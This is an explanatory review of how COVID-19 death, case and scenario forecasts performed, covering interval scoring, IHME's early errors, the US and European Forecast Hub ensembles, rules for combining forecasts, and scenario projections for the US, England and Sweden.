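Lower scores are better. Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the limits they believe. Raising the upper limit by one death adds 1 to the width, and so to the score, but reduces the penalty by 2/α if the outcome is higher still. The increase and the expected reduction are equal when the chance of a higher outcome is α/2, which is where an honest forecaster would put the upper limit.

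Suppose two teams forecast a state's deaths for next week with 95% intervals, so that 2/α is 40, and 900 people die.

| Forecast | Interval | Width | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and wrong | 600 to 700 | 100 | 40 × 200 = 8,000 | 8,100 |
| Wide and right | 400 to 1,400 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

If there had been 650 deaths, the narrow forecast would have had the better (lower) score, 100 against 1,000. It would still have scored better if the outcome had fallen outside its interval by up to 22 deaths.

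The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K intervals with the median forecast m. If y is the outcome,

WIS = [½·|y − m| + Σ (αk/2)·ISk] / (K + ½)

If the medians above are 650 and 800, the narrow forecast scores 218 and the wide one 50. The WIS is measured in deaths, and for a forecast without intervals it equals the absolute error. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts from many teams, uses 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in the field.

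Which forecast ranks higher can still depend on the choice of score. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, one forecast of the hospital beds needed has an average of 60, and another, with a smaller spread, has an average of 80. The hospital then needs 190. The first forecast ranks higher under the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second ranks higher under the WIS because its numbers were closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds with the first forecast and 128 with the second. Bracher and colleagues suggest choosing the score according to the consequences of different errors.

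### The IHME model

On 25 March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington began publishing four-month forecasts of deaths and hospital demand for every US state. The forecasts featured in White House press conferences, including the one on 31 March.

IHME's first model was a statistical curve fitted to deaths, and such a curve can forecast badly after the peak. Cumulative deaths in a wave follow an S shape, and daily deaths are its slope. If the modeller chooses a symmetric S, forecast daily deaths must fall exactly as fast as they rose. For example, if daily deaths follow a bell-shaped curve and climb from a tenth of their peak to the peak in three weeks, they fall back to a tenth three weeks after the peak and to one ten-thousandth of the peak after six weeks.

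There is no reason to expect this symmetry under a lockdown, because an epidemic can grow much faster than it shrinks. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that Rt in Europe was 3.8 before the measures and 0.66 after them. At those values, infections would fall about eight times more slowly than they had risen.

IHME's errors in late April look like the result of such a curve. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) found that IHME's next-day forecasts from 17 April to the end of the month were too low in the typical state. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) found that in late April the model predicted COVID-19 patients in New York State would need no intensive care beds by mid-May, when they still needed many.

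Earlier, between 30 March and 2 April, next-day deaths fell outside IHME's 95% intervals in 51% to 76% of states, where about 5% would be normal. On 30 March, deaths were below the interval in 47% of states, and the next day they were above it in 51%. Irregular reporting of deaths was probably part of the cause, since an epidemic does not change direction overnight, but the intervals should have been wide enough to account for that.

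IHME revised the model in early April, and the intervals' coverage of next-day deaths rose to between 74% and 100%. Marchant and colleagues attribute the improvement to wider intervals, since the central forecasts did not become more accurate. After another revision in early May, the intervals narrowed and coverage fell to 45%, this time mostly because the forecasts were too high.

Chin and colleagues also compared IHME with three other models of daily deaths in New York State up to 5 June.

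| Model | First forecast | Daily deaths outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | 25 March | 46% in March, 26% in April, 47% from 4 May |
| Youyang Gu, an independent modeller | 2 April | 31% |
| University of Texas at Austin | 14 April | 15% one day ahead, 68% at 14 days |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | 16 April | 40% one day ahead, 9% at 14 days |

Only 10.2% of all central forecasts came within 10% of the recorded deaths. That is a harsh standard for daily counts, because the records varied between sources. Chin and colleagues found five sources with different daily figures for New York, including one that listed a negative number of deaths for 19 April. But unreliable records can't explain the errors in the early forecasts of intensive care. The intervals that IHME issued between 25 and 31 March for bed use on 1 April were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, yet they lay entirely above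 the true number.

Chin and colleagues link such overestimates to a New York directive of 25 March that had grave consequences. Under the directive, hospitals discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes because officials expected to run out of beds. But IHME published its first forecast on the day of the directive, so officials must have based their expectation largely on something else.

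IHME used the curve for published forecasts until 29 April. On 4 May it added an SEIR model as a second stage, and on 29 May it replaced the first stage with a flexible curve relating deaths to cases. *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States* (Reiner, Barber and colleagues, 2020) explains that simple statistical models were sufficient at first, but that IHME needed to model transmission directly once states began to relax their restrictions. This is a good reason, but it omits the poor coverage in March, before any state had reopened.

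With its new method, IHME at first still forecast less accurately than at least one rival. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020) compared the two models' forecasts of state deaths 12 days ahead, on six dates between May and September. IHME's average error was larger every time. It was 14% larger on 5 May and almost three times as large on 25 August. The rival's developers made the comparison, so it may favour their model.

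### Error by horizon

Members of IHME's own team published one of the main international comparisons, *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021). They screened 386 public models and found only seven that covered at least five countries and had an archive of dated forecasts, so nobody could have checked most of the others this way. For forecasts issued in October 2020, the median error in cumulative deaths grew from 1.0% at one week to 26.9% at 12 weeks. IHME's error at 12 weeks was 24.6%, the second lowest.

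Cumulative deaths are easy to forecast, though Friedman and colleagues call this performance surprisingly good. Suppose a country has had 100,000 deaths and has another 10,000 over the next six weeks. A forecast of 5,000 new deaths misses half of them, but its error in the cumulative total is only 4.5%. The researchers also shifted every forecast to match the recorded deaths on its release date, which removes any error in the starting point.

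The models were much worse at predicting when daily deaths would peak. Forecasts issued one week before a peak missed its date by a median of 8 days, and those issued eight weeks before missed by a median of 29. The "one week" group includes forecasts made 7 to 13 days ahead, so always predicting that deaths would peak on the day of the forecast would have been only slightly less accurate. This error matters more to a hospital manager than the error in the cumulative total, because the manager needs to know when demand will start to fall.

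Forecasts were also least reliable when the epidemic was changing fastest. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. While cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the 95% prediction intervals contained the reported number of cases. A model can therefore score well on average over a year and still fail in the weeks when officials most need a warning.

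### Accurate forecasts with overconfident intervals

A model's central forecast can be accurate even when its interval misstates the uncertainty. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) tested central forecasts and intervals separately for 22 models, using forecasts of weekly deaths four weeks ahead in 49 states during 2021.

The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the recorded deaths by the forecast. To test whether the stated uncertainty was right, they used the five percentiles each team gave for its forecasts: the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th. These percentiles form six ranges, which should contain 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the outcomes. The researchers counted the outcomes in each range and calculated how likely a mismatch at least that large would be if the percentiles were right. They rejected a model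 if this probability was below 5% in the typical state.

Sixteen of the 22 models failed. Five of the six that passed had the five least informative forecasts, which broadly means the widest ones. Of the four models with the best central forecasts, only one was among the seven with the best uncertainty estimates. The model mentioned most in the media was among the four most accurate, but its uncertainty estimates were in the bottom third. Colonna and colleagues identify the models only by letter, but the order of their list indicates that this one was IHME's.

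The test is probably somewhat too strict because it treats each week as independent. A team that misses a turning point in the epidemic will be wrong for several weeks in a row, and the test counts each week as separate evidence against it. This could explain some of the 16 failures but is unlikely to explain most of them, since other studies also found overconfidence.

The study's baseline forecast simply assumed that deaths would stay at the last recorded weekly level, with a spread based on past changes. Its central forecasts were more accurate than those of 17 models, and its uncertainty estimates were the third best. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of models did no better at forecasting cases than an assumption of no change. However, the Forecast Hub's evaluation of death forecasts, which used the WIS, found that most models beat the baseline.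 Colonna and colleagues think the different scores and sets of forecasts probably explain part of the disagreement. So the evidence that most models were overconfident is stronger than the evidence that most were no better than a simple baseline.

### Had forecasting failed?

In June 2020, well before most of these results, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that the causes were poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and a focus on COVID-19 deaths to the exclusion of other harms. All three had worked on one or both of the early studies of IHME's forecasts, so those studies are not independent support for their case. The paper's most striking example is a Massachusetts General Hospital model that predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, when the actual number was 896.

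At least one of the predictions about reopening that they listed as failed turned out to be close to correct. In June, Ashish Jha of Harvard said that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September. They noted that daily deaths had since fallen well below the rate he had assumed. Reiner and colleagues give the recorded total on 21 September as 199,213.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that both the forecasters and their critics were wrong. A quantity has a fat tail if the probability of exceeding x falls only as a power of x, roughly as x^(−a). If a is 1 or less, the quantity has no finite average, and a single new event can outweigh all previous ones combined, however many have been observed. Cirillo and Taleb had estimated from 72 historical epidemics that a was below 1. If that is right, it makes no sense to forecast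 the average death toll of a pandemic, and one outcome can't show whether a forecaster was skilled.

Exponential growth helps explain such tails. Suppose infections are equally likely to grow at 10% or 20% a day, compounded continuously. After 30 days they will have multiplied by 20 or by 403, an average of 212. A forecaster who used the average rate of 15% would get 90. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the expected toll, and Taleb and colleagues conclude that it strengthens the case for acting early.

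Ioannidis and colleagues objected that the 72 epidemics were the most famous in history, and that thousands of others with more than 1,000 deaths had probably gone unrecorded. Taleb and colleagues answered that a study of extremes is supposed to select extremes, and that random subsets of 30 epidemics gave similar results. Their answer holds for the shape of the tail, which depends on the largest events, but not for the probability that a newly detected outbreak will become one of them. That probability would be much lower if the list omitted thousands of smaller outbreaks, and drawing subsets from the same 72 epidemics cannot test for such omissions.

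Taleb and colleagues also argued that nobody can judge a forecast by its later accuracy if it prompted people to act. This is a sound defence of a warning about the coming months, but not of IHME's next-day intervals. The people who died on 31 March had caught the virus weeks earlier, so no reaction to a forecast could have changed their number. Fat tails don't excuse the intervals either, because deaths over the next few days come almost entirely from people who are already ill. The critics were therefore right to compare short-term forecasts with outcomes, and right that the first ones did badly.

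Taleb's argument is the stronger one on whether to act in March, and Ioannidis and colleagues accepted much of it. They wrote that until better data arrive, "immediate better-safe-than-sorry responses are legitimate", but they disagreed with him about how long to continue. They wanted governments to compare extreme estimates of the harm from lockdowns with extreme estimates of deaths from the virus, and cited a possible 1.4 million additional tuberculosis deaths by 2025. The principle is reasonable, although the tuberculosis figure is also a long-range projection of the kind they distrusted. Taleb and colleagues did not defend long lockdowns, which they considered the result of failing to quarantine travellers and limit superspreading early on. But they rejected ordinary cost-benefit analysis for such risks, and so gave governments little guidance on when the harm from lockdowns had become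 too great.

Chin and colleagues proposed that models should pass real-time tests, specified in advance as in a clinical trial, before policymakers receive their results. Testing the first forecasts of a new virus this way would have meant delaying them until there were deaths to compare them with. Such tests became feasible within weeks, and from April 2020 researchers could score forecasts from the Forecast Hub's dated public record.

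## What combining many models achieved

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began in early April 2020 as a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Many teams were already publishing forecasts, but these were hard to compare because they used different formats and covered different dates and outcomes. The Hub put them into one format, which made them comparable and let it combine them each week into a single ensemble forecast that the CDC used in its official communications.

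### How the Hub worked

*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules for submitting forecasts. For the first month, the Hub's staff copied forecasts from the teams' websites and converted them. From May, teams had to submit their own files, giving their forecasts of deaths as 23 quantiles, at levels from 1% to 99%. A 90% quantile of 500 deaths, for example, means that the team sees a 90% chance of at most 500. The Hub asked for only seven quantiles for cases, which teams could forecast for each of more than 3,000 counties.

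Anyone could submit forecasts to the Hub using any method, and the Hub did not collect code. A team had to submit by Monday to enter that week's ensemble. Automated checks rejected files with formatting errors and, in general, files that arrived more than two days after the forecast date. Every file stayed public with a time stamp, even after a team submitted a new version to correct a bug. The Hub also issued a baseline forecast of no change as a benchmark for the teams.

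By 3 May 2022, more than 90 teams had submitted over 92 million predictions. That total is inflated because each quantile counts as a separate prediction. One file with four weeks of death forecasts for 50 states contains 4,600 predictions, and a single misjudgement about the epidemic can make most of them inaccurate.

The format also leaves out information that planners need. It doesn't describe outcomes beyond the 99% quantile or show whether bad weeks in neighbouring states are likely to coincide. Planners therefore can't use the quantiles to calculate the chance that several neighbouring states will run out of beds at the same time.

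### Three ways to combine forecasts

Suppose three teams forecast a state's deaths for next week, and Team C expects far more than the others. The last three rows of the table show the results of combining their forecasts under different rules. The pooled row is based on the assumption that each team's forecast is a bell-shaped distribution.

| Forecast | 2.5% quantile | Median | 97.5% quantile |
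|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Team B | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Team C | 360 | 500 | 640 |
| Mean of quantiles | 180 | 240 | 300 |
| Median of quantiles | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Pooled distributions | 85 | 121 | 603 |

The mean of quantiles is the average of the three numbers in each column. Team C's numbers raise it to a range of 180 to 300 deaths, which none of the three teams considers likely.

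The median of quantiles is the middle number in each column, which here is always Team B's. It would stay the same even if Team C had forecast 5,000 deaths.

Pooling averages probabilities instead of numbers of deaths. If F_A(x) is Team A's probability of at most x deaths, the pooled probability is

F(x) = [F_A(x) + F_B(x) + F_C(x)] / 3

The result keeps both possibilities, with a two-thirds chance of roughly 80 to 140 deaths and a one-third chance of several hundred.

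The best rule depends on why Team C disagrees. If its program has a bug, the median removes the error, while a hospital relying on the pooled forecast would prepare for 600 deaths unnecessarily. But if only Team C has noticed a dangerous new variant, the median discards the one useful warning.

Disagreement between teams widens a pooled forecast but not the mean of quantiles. With the mean of quantiles, the width of the combined interval is the average of the teams' widths, here (40 + 40 + 280)/3 = 120 deaths. If Team C had given 480 to 520, the combined interval would be only 40 deaths wide, even though the teams disagreed by hundreds. The variance of a pooled forecast is the average of the teams' variances plus the variance of their central forecasts.

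The Hub first combined its models' forecasts of weekly deaths by taking their mean, then switched to the median in late July 2020. A similar hub for Europe started with the mean in March 2021 and switched to the median that July. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, explain that highly anomalous forecasts had made the European ensemble's uncertainty ranges extremely wide.

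### The ensemble's record on deaths

The most detailed test of the US ensemble is *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022). It covers forecasts of weekly deaths in the whole country, the 50 states and four other jurisdictions over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Twenty-eight models, including the Hub's baseline and ensemble, submitted complete forecasts in at least 60% of those weeks.

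The researchers compared each model's weighted interval score (WIS) with the baseline's, adjusting for how difficult the model's forecasts were. A relative WIS below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. The table shows results for six of the 28 models, covering forecasts for the 50 states one to four weeks ahead.

| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
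|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% | 47% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 59% | 25% |
| Hub baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% | 46% |

Eighteen of the 27 other models beat the baseline, and the ensemble had the best score. But its lead over the best single model was tiny, and that model's intervals were about as reliable as the ensemble's. The ensemble's main advantage was that officials could use it without knowing which team would turn out best, which nobody could have known in June 2020, when the Hub first issued an ensemble for weekly deaths.

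The ensemble was also the most consistent model. It ranked in the top half for more than 75% of the outcomes it forecast, which no other model achieved, and only the ensemble beat the baseline in every location. Yet it gave the best forecast less often than any other model. This is to be expected of a median, because when deaths turn out unusually high or low, some team with a more extreme forecast will usually have come closer.

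Extra data did not guarantee accuracy. Of the seven best individual models, four used data beyond counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths, such as data on movement, and three did not. The best models included both simulations of transmission and mainly statistical models. These comparisons can't show which features helped, because the teams differed in many ways and some changed their models over time.

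Among teams that forecast all 50 states, error was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one. At 20 weeks, which only two teams attempted for every state, it was 2.9 to 4 times the one-week error. Much of the increase came from deaths exceeding the forecasts, so the models had underestimated the chance that deaths would rise. But the baseline's accuracy fell even faster than that of most models. Only 11 models beat it at one week, compared with 19 at four weeks. The models therefore added more at four weeks, even though their own forecasts were less accurate, because last week's deaths are already a good guide to next week's.

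### Comparing the rules

The Hub's organisers and many of the forecasters carried out that evaluation themselves. Kathryn and James Taylor of the University of Oxford used the same public archive to test other ways of combining forecasts. In *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* (2022), they applied ten rules to forecasts from 60 models up to January 2022. The table compares four of the rules with the simple mean on the WIS, averaged over the United States, the 50 states and the District of Columbia.

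| Rule | Weekly deaths | Cumulative deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7% better | 43% better |
| Weights based on past accuracy | 4% better | 23% better |
| Only the model with the best past record | 20% worse | 18% better |
| Lowest lower limit and highest upper limit | 252% worse | 318% worse |

The weights in the second row are inversely proportional to each model's past interval score, so a model with half the average score of another gets twice the weight. This rule performed best for the 95% intervals of weekly deaths, where it beat the mean by 12%, while the median beat the mean by 8%.

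The model with the best past record performed worse than the simple mean for weekly deaths and much worse than the median for both outcomes. This is practical evidence against relying on whichever model has done best so far, because models that did well in one phase of the epidemic often did poorly in the next.

The median's large lead for cumulative deaths probably comes from a few extreme forecasts. The median was 9% better than the mean in the first half of the test and 66% better in the second, when the outliers seem to have been worse. In an earlier study of cumulative deaths up to January 2021, Taylor and Taylor found that the mean generally beat the median after the first ten weeks. The better rule therefore depends on how many outliers the set of forecasts contains. Both the Hub and the Taylors excluded impossible forecasts, such as those with more deaths than a state had people.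 Without this screening, the mean might have done even worse.

None of the 27 individual models with enough forecasts of weekly deaths beat the simple mean on the weighted interval score (WIS) across all locations, and the closest was 39% worse. This is hard to reconcile with Cramer and colleagues' scores, in which the best single model was only about 3% behind the ensemble. Combining models helped in both studies, but its advantage over the best single model remains uncertain.

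In Europe, Sherratt and colleagues compared the ensemble with 29 models of cases or deaths in 32 countries between March 2021 and March 2022. Measured by relative weighted interval score (WIS), the ensemble did better than 91% of the participating models' death forecasts and 83% of their case forecasts. Combining forecasts by their median instead of their mean improved the results more than any scheme for weighting the models did. These scores compare models with each other, so a high rank does not mean the forecasts were accurate enough to plan with.

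Chin and colleagues had asked for tests specified in advance, and researchers in Germany and Poland ran one. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers 13 teams' forecasts over ten weeks from October 2020. The ensemble did well, especially on interval coverage, but did not clearly beat the individual models. In the follow-up, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, ensembles performed very well from January to April 2021, when restrictions changed little, but the March rebound in cases caused by the Alpha variant was hard to predict.

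### Turning points

The US ensemble had the same weakness. Cramer and colleagues found that in states with severe waves, forecasts of deaths were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell within the ensemble's 95% intervals. In Louisiana and Michigan at least 95% did, but only because the intervals were very wide. In early December 2020, as the deadliest winter wave was building, 15 of 26 other models gave better four-week forecasts than the ensemble.

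Case forecasts were worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* shows that only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories. The ensemble was one of them, but in November 2020 even its one-week 95% intervals contained the reported number of cases less than half the time. When cases were at their peak, teams most often forecast an increase. The baseline, which never forecasts a change, did better than most teams while cases were rising or falling, simply because its intervals were wider.

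One entry, LNQ-ens1, did better than the Hub's ensemble on most measures. It itself combined three machine-learning models, and its makers adjusted the weights by hand each week. They stopped submitting in June 2021, so their method was not tested on the Delta and Omicron waves, two of the hardest periods to forecast.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because people usually test positive well before they die, so reported cases give advance notice of deaths. Forecasters of cases had no equally reliable early signal. This is unfortunate because a good forecast of cases would give planners more time to act than a good forecast of deaths.

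In September 2021, the Hub shortened its main ensemble's case forecasts from four weeks to one because the longer ones were unreliable. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts that December. In the last set it published, as Omicron spread, the ensemble's WIS was the worst on record, and in most locations the reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

### Why averaging leaves shared errors

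Averaging works because models err in different directions. Suppose each model's error is b + u, where b is the same for all the models and u is specific to one of them. If the individual errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ², the expected squared error of the mean of M models is

b² + σ²/M

Adding models reduces the second term but not the first. If σ is 100 deaths and there is no shared error, combining 40 models reduces the typical error from 100 deaths to 16. With a shared error of 70 deaths, it falls only from 122 to 72, and adding more models can't bring it below 70. Taking the median doesn't help either, because if every forecast is too low, so is the median.

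The models were likely to make the same mistakes because many shared inputs and assumptions. Of the 28 models of deaths that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, 24 used reported cases as an input, so a change in testing could distort most of their forecasts at once. Only seven of the 28, and three of the 26 models of cases, explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change over the forecast period. Models that leave out such changes tend to extend the current trend, which would explain why so many forecasts were too low in rising waves and too high in falling ones.

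Adding different kinds of model can make the errors more independent, but it can also add bad forecasts. Taylor and Taylor found that for weekly deaths, the mean of the compartmental models alone was 5% better than the mean of all the models. The median, however, was better when it included all the models. It could benefit from the variety because the worst forecasts affected it less.

Agreement among the models in an ensemble is weak evidence that they are right, as was the agreement between the Imperial and LSHTM groups in March 2020. The combined interval may be narrow because the teams know the answer, or only because they made the same assumptions.

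British modellers deliberately built one such assumption, that policy and behaviour would not change, into SPI-M-O's medium-term projections. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections* describes how government and academic groups combined several models into a single projection of hospital admissions, bed occupancy and deaths in England. This could even out differences in how the models fitted the latest data, but it could not prepare anyone for a change in policy or behaviour. For that, modellers need scenarios with different assumptions. A separate US project, the Scenario Modeling Hub, began combining projections for such scenarios in December 2020.

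### Hubs after the pandemic

Forecasting hubs are now much easier to set up. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that checks teams' files, combines their forecasts, scores them and displays the results. Nearly two dozen hubs use it, including some run or used by the CDC, its European counterpart and California's health department. FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting project, began in 2013 and helped inspire the COVID-19 hub. It adopted the software for the 2023–2024 season.

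With these tools, researchers could start collecting comparable forecasts sooner in the next pandemic than in 2020. They would still have to decide how to treat outliers, since the software can either average quantiles or pool distributions. In the first weeks of a new disease, they would have no record of which teams had been accurate, so an outlier could as easily be the only good forecast as the result of a programming error.

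## How long-range scenarios compared with events

Governments could not rely on forecasts for the next few weeks to decide when to reopen a country or to predict what a vaccination campaign would achieve by winter. Modellers therefore wrote scenarios that ran for months, which are much harder to check. Suppose a team projects 50,000 deaths if 70% of adults accept a vaccine, but 80% accept it and 20,000 people die. The projection could have been exactly right or badly wrong for 70% uptake, because the difference of 30,000 deaths combines the error in the assumed uptake with any error the model would have made with the correct uptake.

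### Fourteen rounds of American scenarios

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these errors in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the Hub published 14 rounds of projections for weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Each round covered 12 to 52 weeks and included four to nine teams, whose probabilities the Hub pooled into an ensemble.

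In every round but the first, the organisers chose two drivers of the epidemic that nobody could predict, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a new variant. They set a low and a high value for each, ideally with the real value in between, and every team ran all four combinations. Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of the 28 drivers, and the real value fell within the range for 14 of those. They found no data detailed enough to check the assumptions about restrictions and compliance with them.

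To test the models themselves, the researchers kept only the parts of each projection whose assumptions had stayed close to reality. They discarded every week after an unforeseen variant passed 50% national prevalence, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. For the remaining weeks, they picked the scenario closest to the recorded vaccination figures and to later estimates of the variants' properties, or two scenarios if the data did not show which was closer. This left 31% of all "scenario-weeks", or combinations of one scenario and one week.

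The table shows how the ensemble did in these weeks. The last two rows give its weighted interval score (WIS) relative to another method's, where a value below 1 means the ensemble did better.

| Measure | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Coverage for the median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| WIS relative to a forecast of no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
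| WIS relative to the Forecast Hub's four-week forecast | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Howerton and colleagues describe the ensemble's coverage as "near target levels", which is generous, because about 21% of outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals, roughly four times the expected 5%. Still, the single models did far worse. The ensemble had the best score in 19 of 42 comparisons (three outcomes in each of 14 rounds) and was among the best three in 39.

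It also clearly beat the assumption of no change overall, though not in every round. It lost to the four-week forecasts, but those had an advantage that grew with time. For week 20 of a scenario, the forecasters had data up to week 16, while the scenario modellers had seen nothing since the start. The scenarios had an advantage too, because the researchers chose the best-matching one afterwards, whereas a forecaster gets only one attempt.

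The chosen scenario-weeks scored better than the rest in only 24 of the 42 comparisons, though they should have done so in all of them if the selection had perfectly isolated the models' own errors. In the other 18, projections with less realistic assumptions came closer to the outcome, which suggests that errors in the assumptions sometimes offset errors in the models.

The ensemble was weakest at anticipating change. Its median was correct about whether an outcome was rising, flat or falling in 43% of cases, against 33% for random guessing, and it showed only 24% of the increases. A planner who used the upper end of the range would have caught more increases but also had more false alarms in quiet periods.

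### How long a scenario stayed relevant

Unforeseen variants made the assumptions out of date in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. The organisers took about five weeks to get from defining the scenarios to publishing the results. They never released one further round, because Omicron appeared before it was ready.

Knowing about a variant in advance didn't guarantee a good projection. In the summer of 2021, the two assumed values for Delta's transmissibility lay on either side of most later estimates, yet the ensemble missed both the timing and the size of the Delta wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that protection from vaccines waned faster than expected and that people had become less cautious while cases were low. The scenarios varied neither factor. The projections did show that cases would probably surge again, which was useful for purposes that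 didn't require accurate numbers.

For the first Omicron wave, the ensemble tracked the weekly figures well for three months and predicted cases and hospital admissions more accurately than the four-week forecasts did. Early data from South Africa had given the organisers good estimates of the variant's properties. Few other uncertainties remained, because Omicron so readily infected people with earlier immunity and behaviour changed so little.

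From early 2022, every round included a hypothetical variant that could evade immunity. Because the organisers had no data to check how far real variants did this, they counted all these scenarios as realistic for the whole period. Planning for such a variant was sensible, but counting the scenarios this way made the later rounds look more durable than the earlier ones. Under this rule, nothing that happened in 2022 could have invalidated the later scenarios, although an unforeseen variant could invalidate one from 2021.

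The evaluation also doesn't test the projected difference between two scenarios, which is often what matters most to a government. The Hub's projections with and without new booster vaccines informed the American decision to recommend the boosters widely from September 2022. After that, nobody could observe what would have happened that autumn without the recommendation. Howerton and colleagues propose, as a further test, rerunning the old models with the conditions that actually occurred, which would at least remove the errors in the assumptions.

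### England's reopening in 2021

In England, three university groups modelled the government's plan to lift its third lockdown in four steps between March and the summer of 2021. The government wanted to know whether any step would overwhelm hospitals, so the modellers often added deliberately cautious assumptions. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (2022), Keeling, Dyson and colleagues compared later events with the projections of one of these groups, their own at the University of Warwick. They judged the match by eye instead of scoring it.

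Their first set dates from 6 February 2021. Hospital admissions in the second half of the year fell well within its 95% intervals, and the central projections gave roughly the right scale. The intervals were wide, however, and the projected deaths were too high. The good match for admissions also depended on several errors that worked in opposite directions:

| Assumption in February 2021 | What happened | Effect on the projection |
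|---|---|---|
| The Alpha variant remains dominant | The more transmissible Delta variant replaced it | Too low |
| Vaccination proceeds very quickly | It was slower | Too low |
| Vaccines give moderate protection | They protected better than assumed | Too high |
| People mix freely once the rules allow it | They remained more cautious | Too high |

The errors were substantial. Delta raised the reproduction number by an estimated 67% (44% to 95%). In the first two sets of projections, the modellers also assumed that vaccinated people who caught the virus were as infectious as anyone else. By the third set, they assumed such people were 40% to 50% less infectious. If Delta had arrived and people had also dropped their precautions at once, the same model would have greatly underestimated the third wave. The accuracy of the February projections is therefore weak evidence that the next set would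 be accurate.

Keeling and colleagues admit that they had "naively assumed" that behaviour would follow the law. They later estimated how cautious people were by adjusting the level of caution in the model until its output matched the epidemic data. By this measure, people became more careful in June 2021 as news of Delta spread, much less careful during the European football championship, and more careful again when a phone app told huge numbers of them to isolate. They attribute these changes to outside events rather than to the steps of the plan.

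The government postponed the last step, which removed all legal limits on social contact, from 21 June to 19 July. In modelling reported that June, *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants* projected a large third wave of infections, hospital admissions and deaths if the step went ahead on the original date, and a substantially smaller one after a month's delay. By 19 July, 68.2% of adults had received two doses of vaccine, according to *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England*. Researchers can compare only the projection for a July reopening with what followed, because the June reopening never took place. The estimated benefit of the delay is the difference between the two projections, so the English data alone cannot confirm it.

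### Sweden without a lockdown

Sweden offers a rarer kind of test because it did not follow the usual advice. In spring 2020 it closed its upper secondary schools and universities and advised older and sick people to keep away from others, but it did not impose a lockdown. In *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity*, Gardner, Willem and colleagues (2020) simulated all 10.09 million residents with a model based on Ferguson's. In mid-April, they projected that this policy would lead to 96,000 deaths by 1 July, with a 95% interval of 52,000 to 183,000. (Their summary box instead gives 96,000 as the toll without any measures and says that current policy would lower it by about 15%.) They expected at least 20,000 intensive care beds to be needed at the peak in the first half of May, 40 times the number Sweden had before the pandemic.

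The interval for deaths reflected uncertainty about the infection fatality ratio, not about how far the virus would spread. In the simulations, half of susceptible people caught the virus by 20 or 27 April, depending on the assumed doubling time. Since 96,000 deaths would be almost 1% of the population, nearly everyone would have had to catch the virus by the end of June at a fatality ratio of around 1%.

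The epidemic was far smaller than Gardner and colleagues had projected. *COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden* describes a compartmental model whose scenario with moderate to strong distancing matched Swedish deaths and hospital demand up to the end of May. In that scenario, patients needed just over 500 intensive care beds, about a fortieth of Gardner's projection. Even the model's worst scenario led to 41,000 deaths by 1 September, excluding any caused by a shortage of intensive care. That is below the lower limit of Gardner's interval, even though Gardner's projection ended two months earlier.

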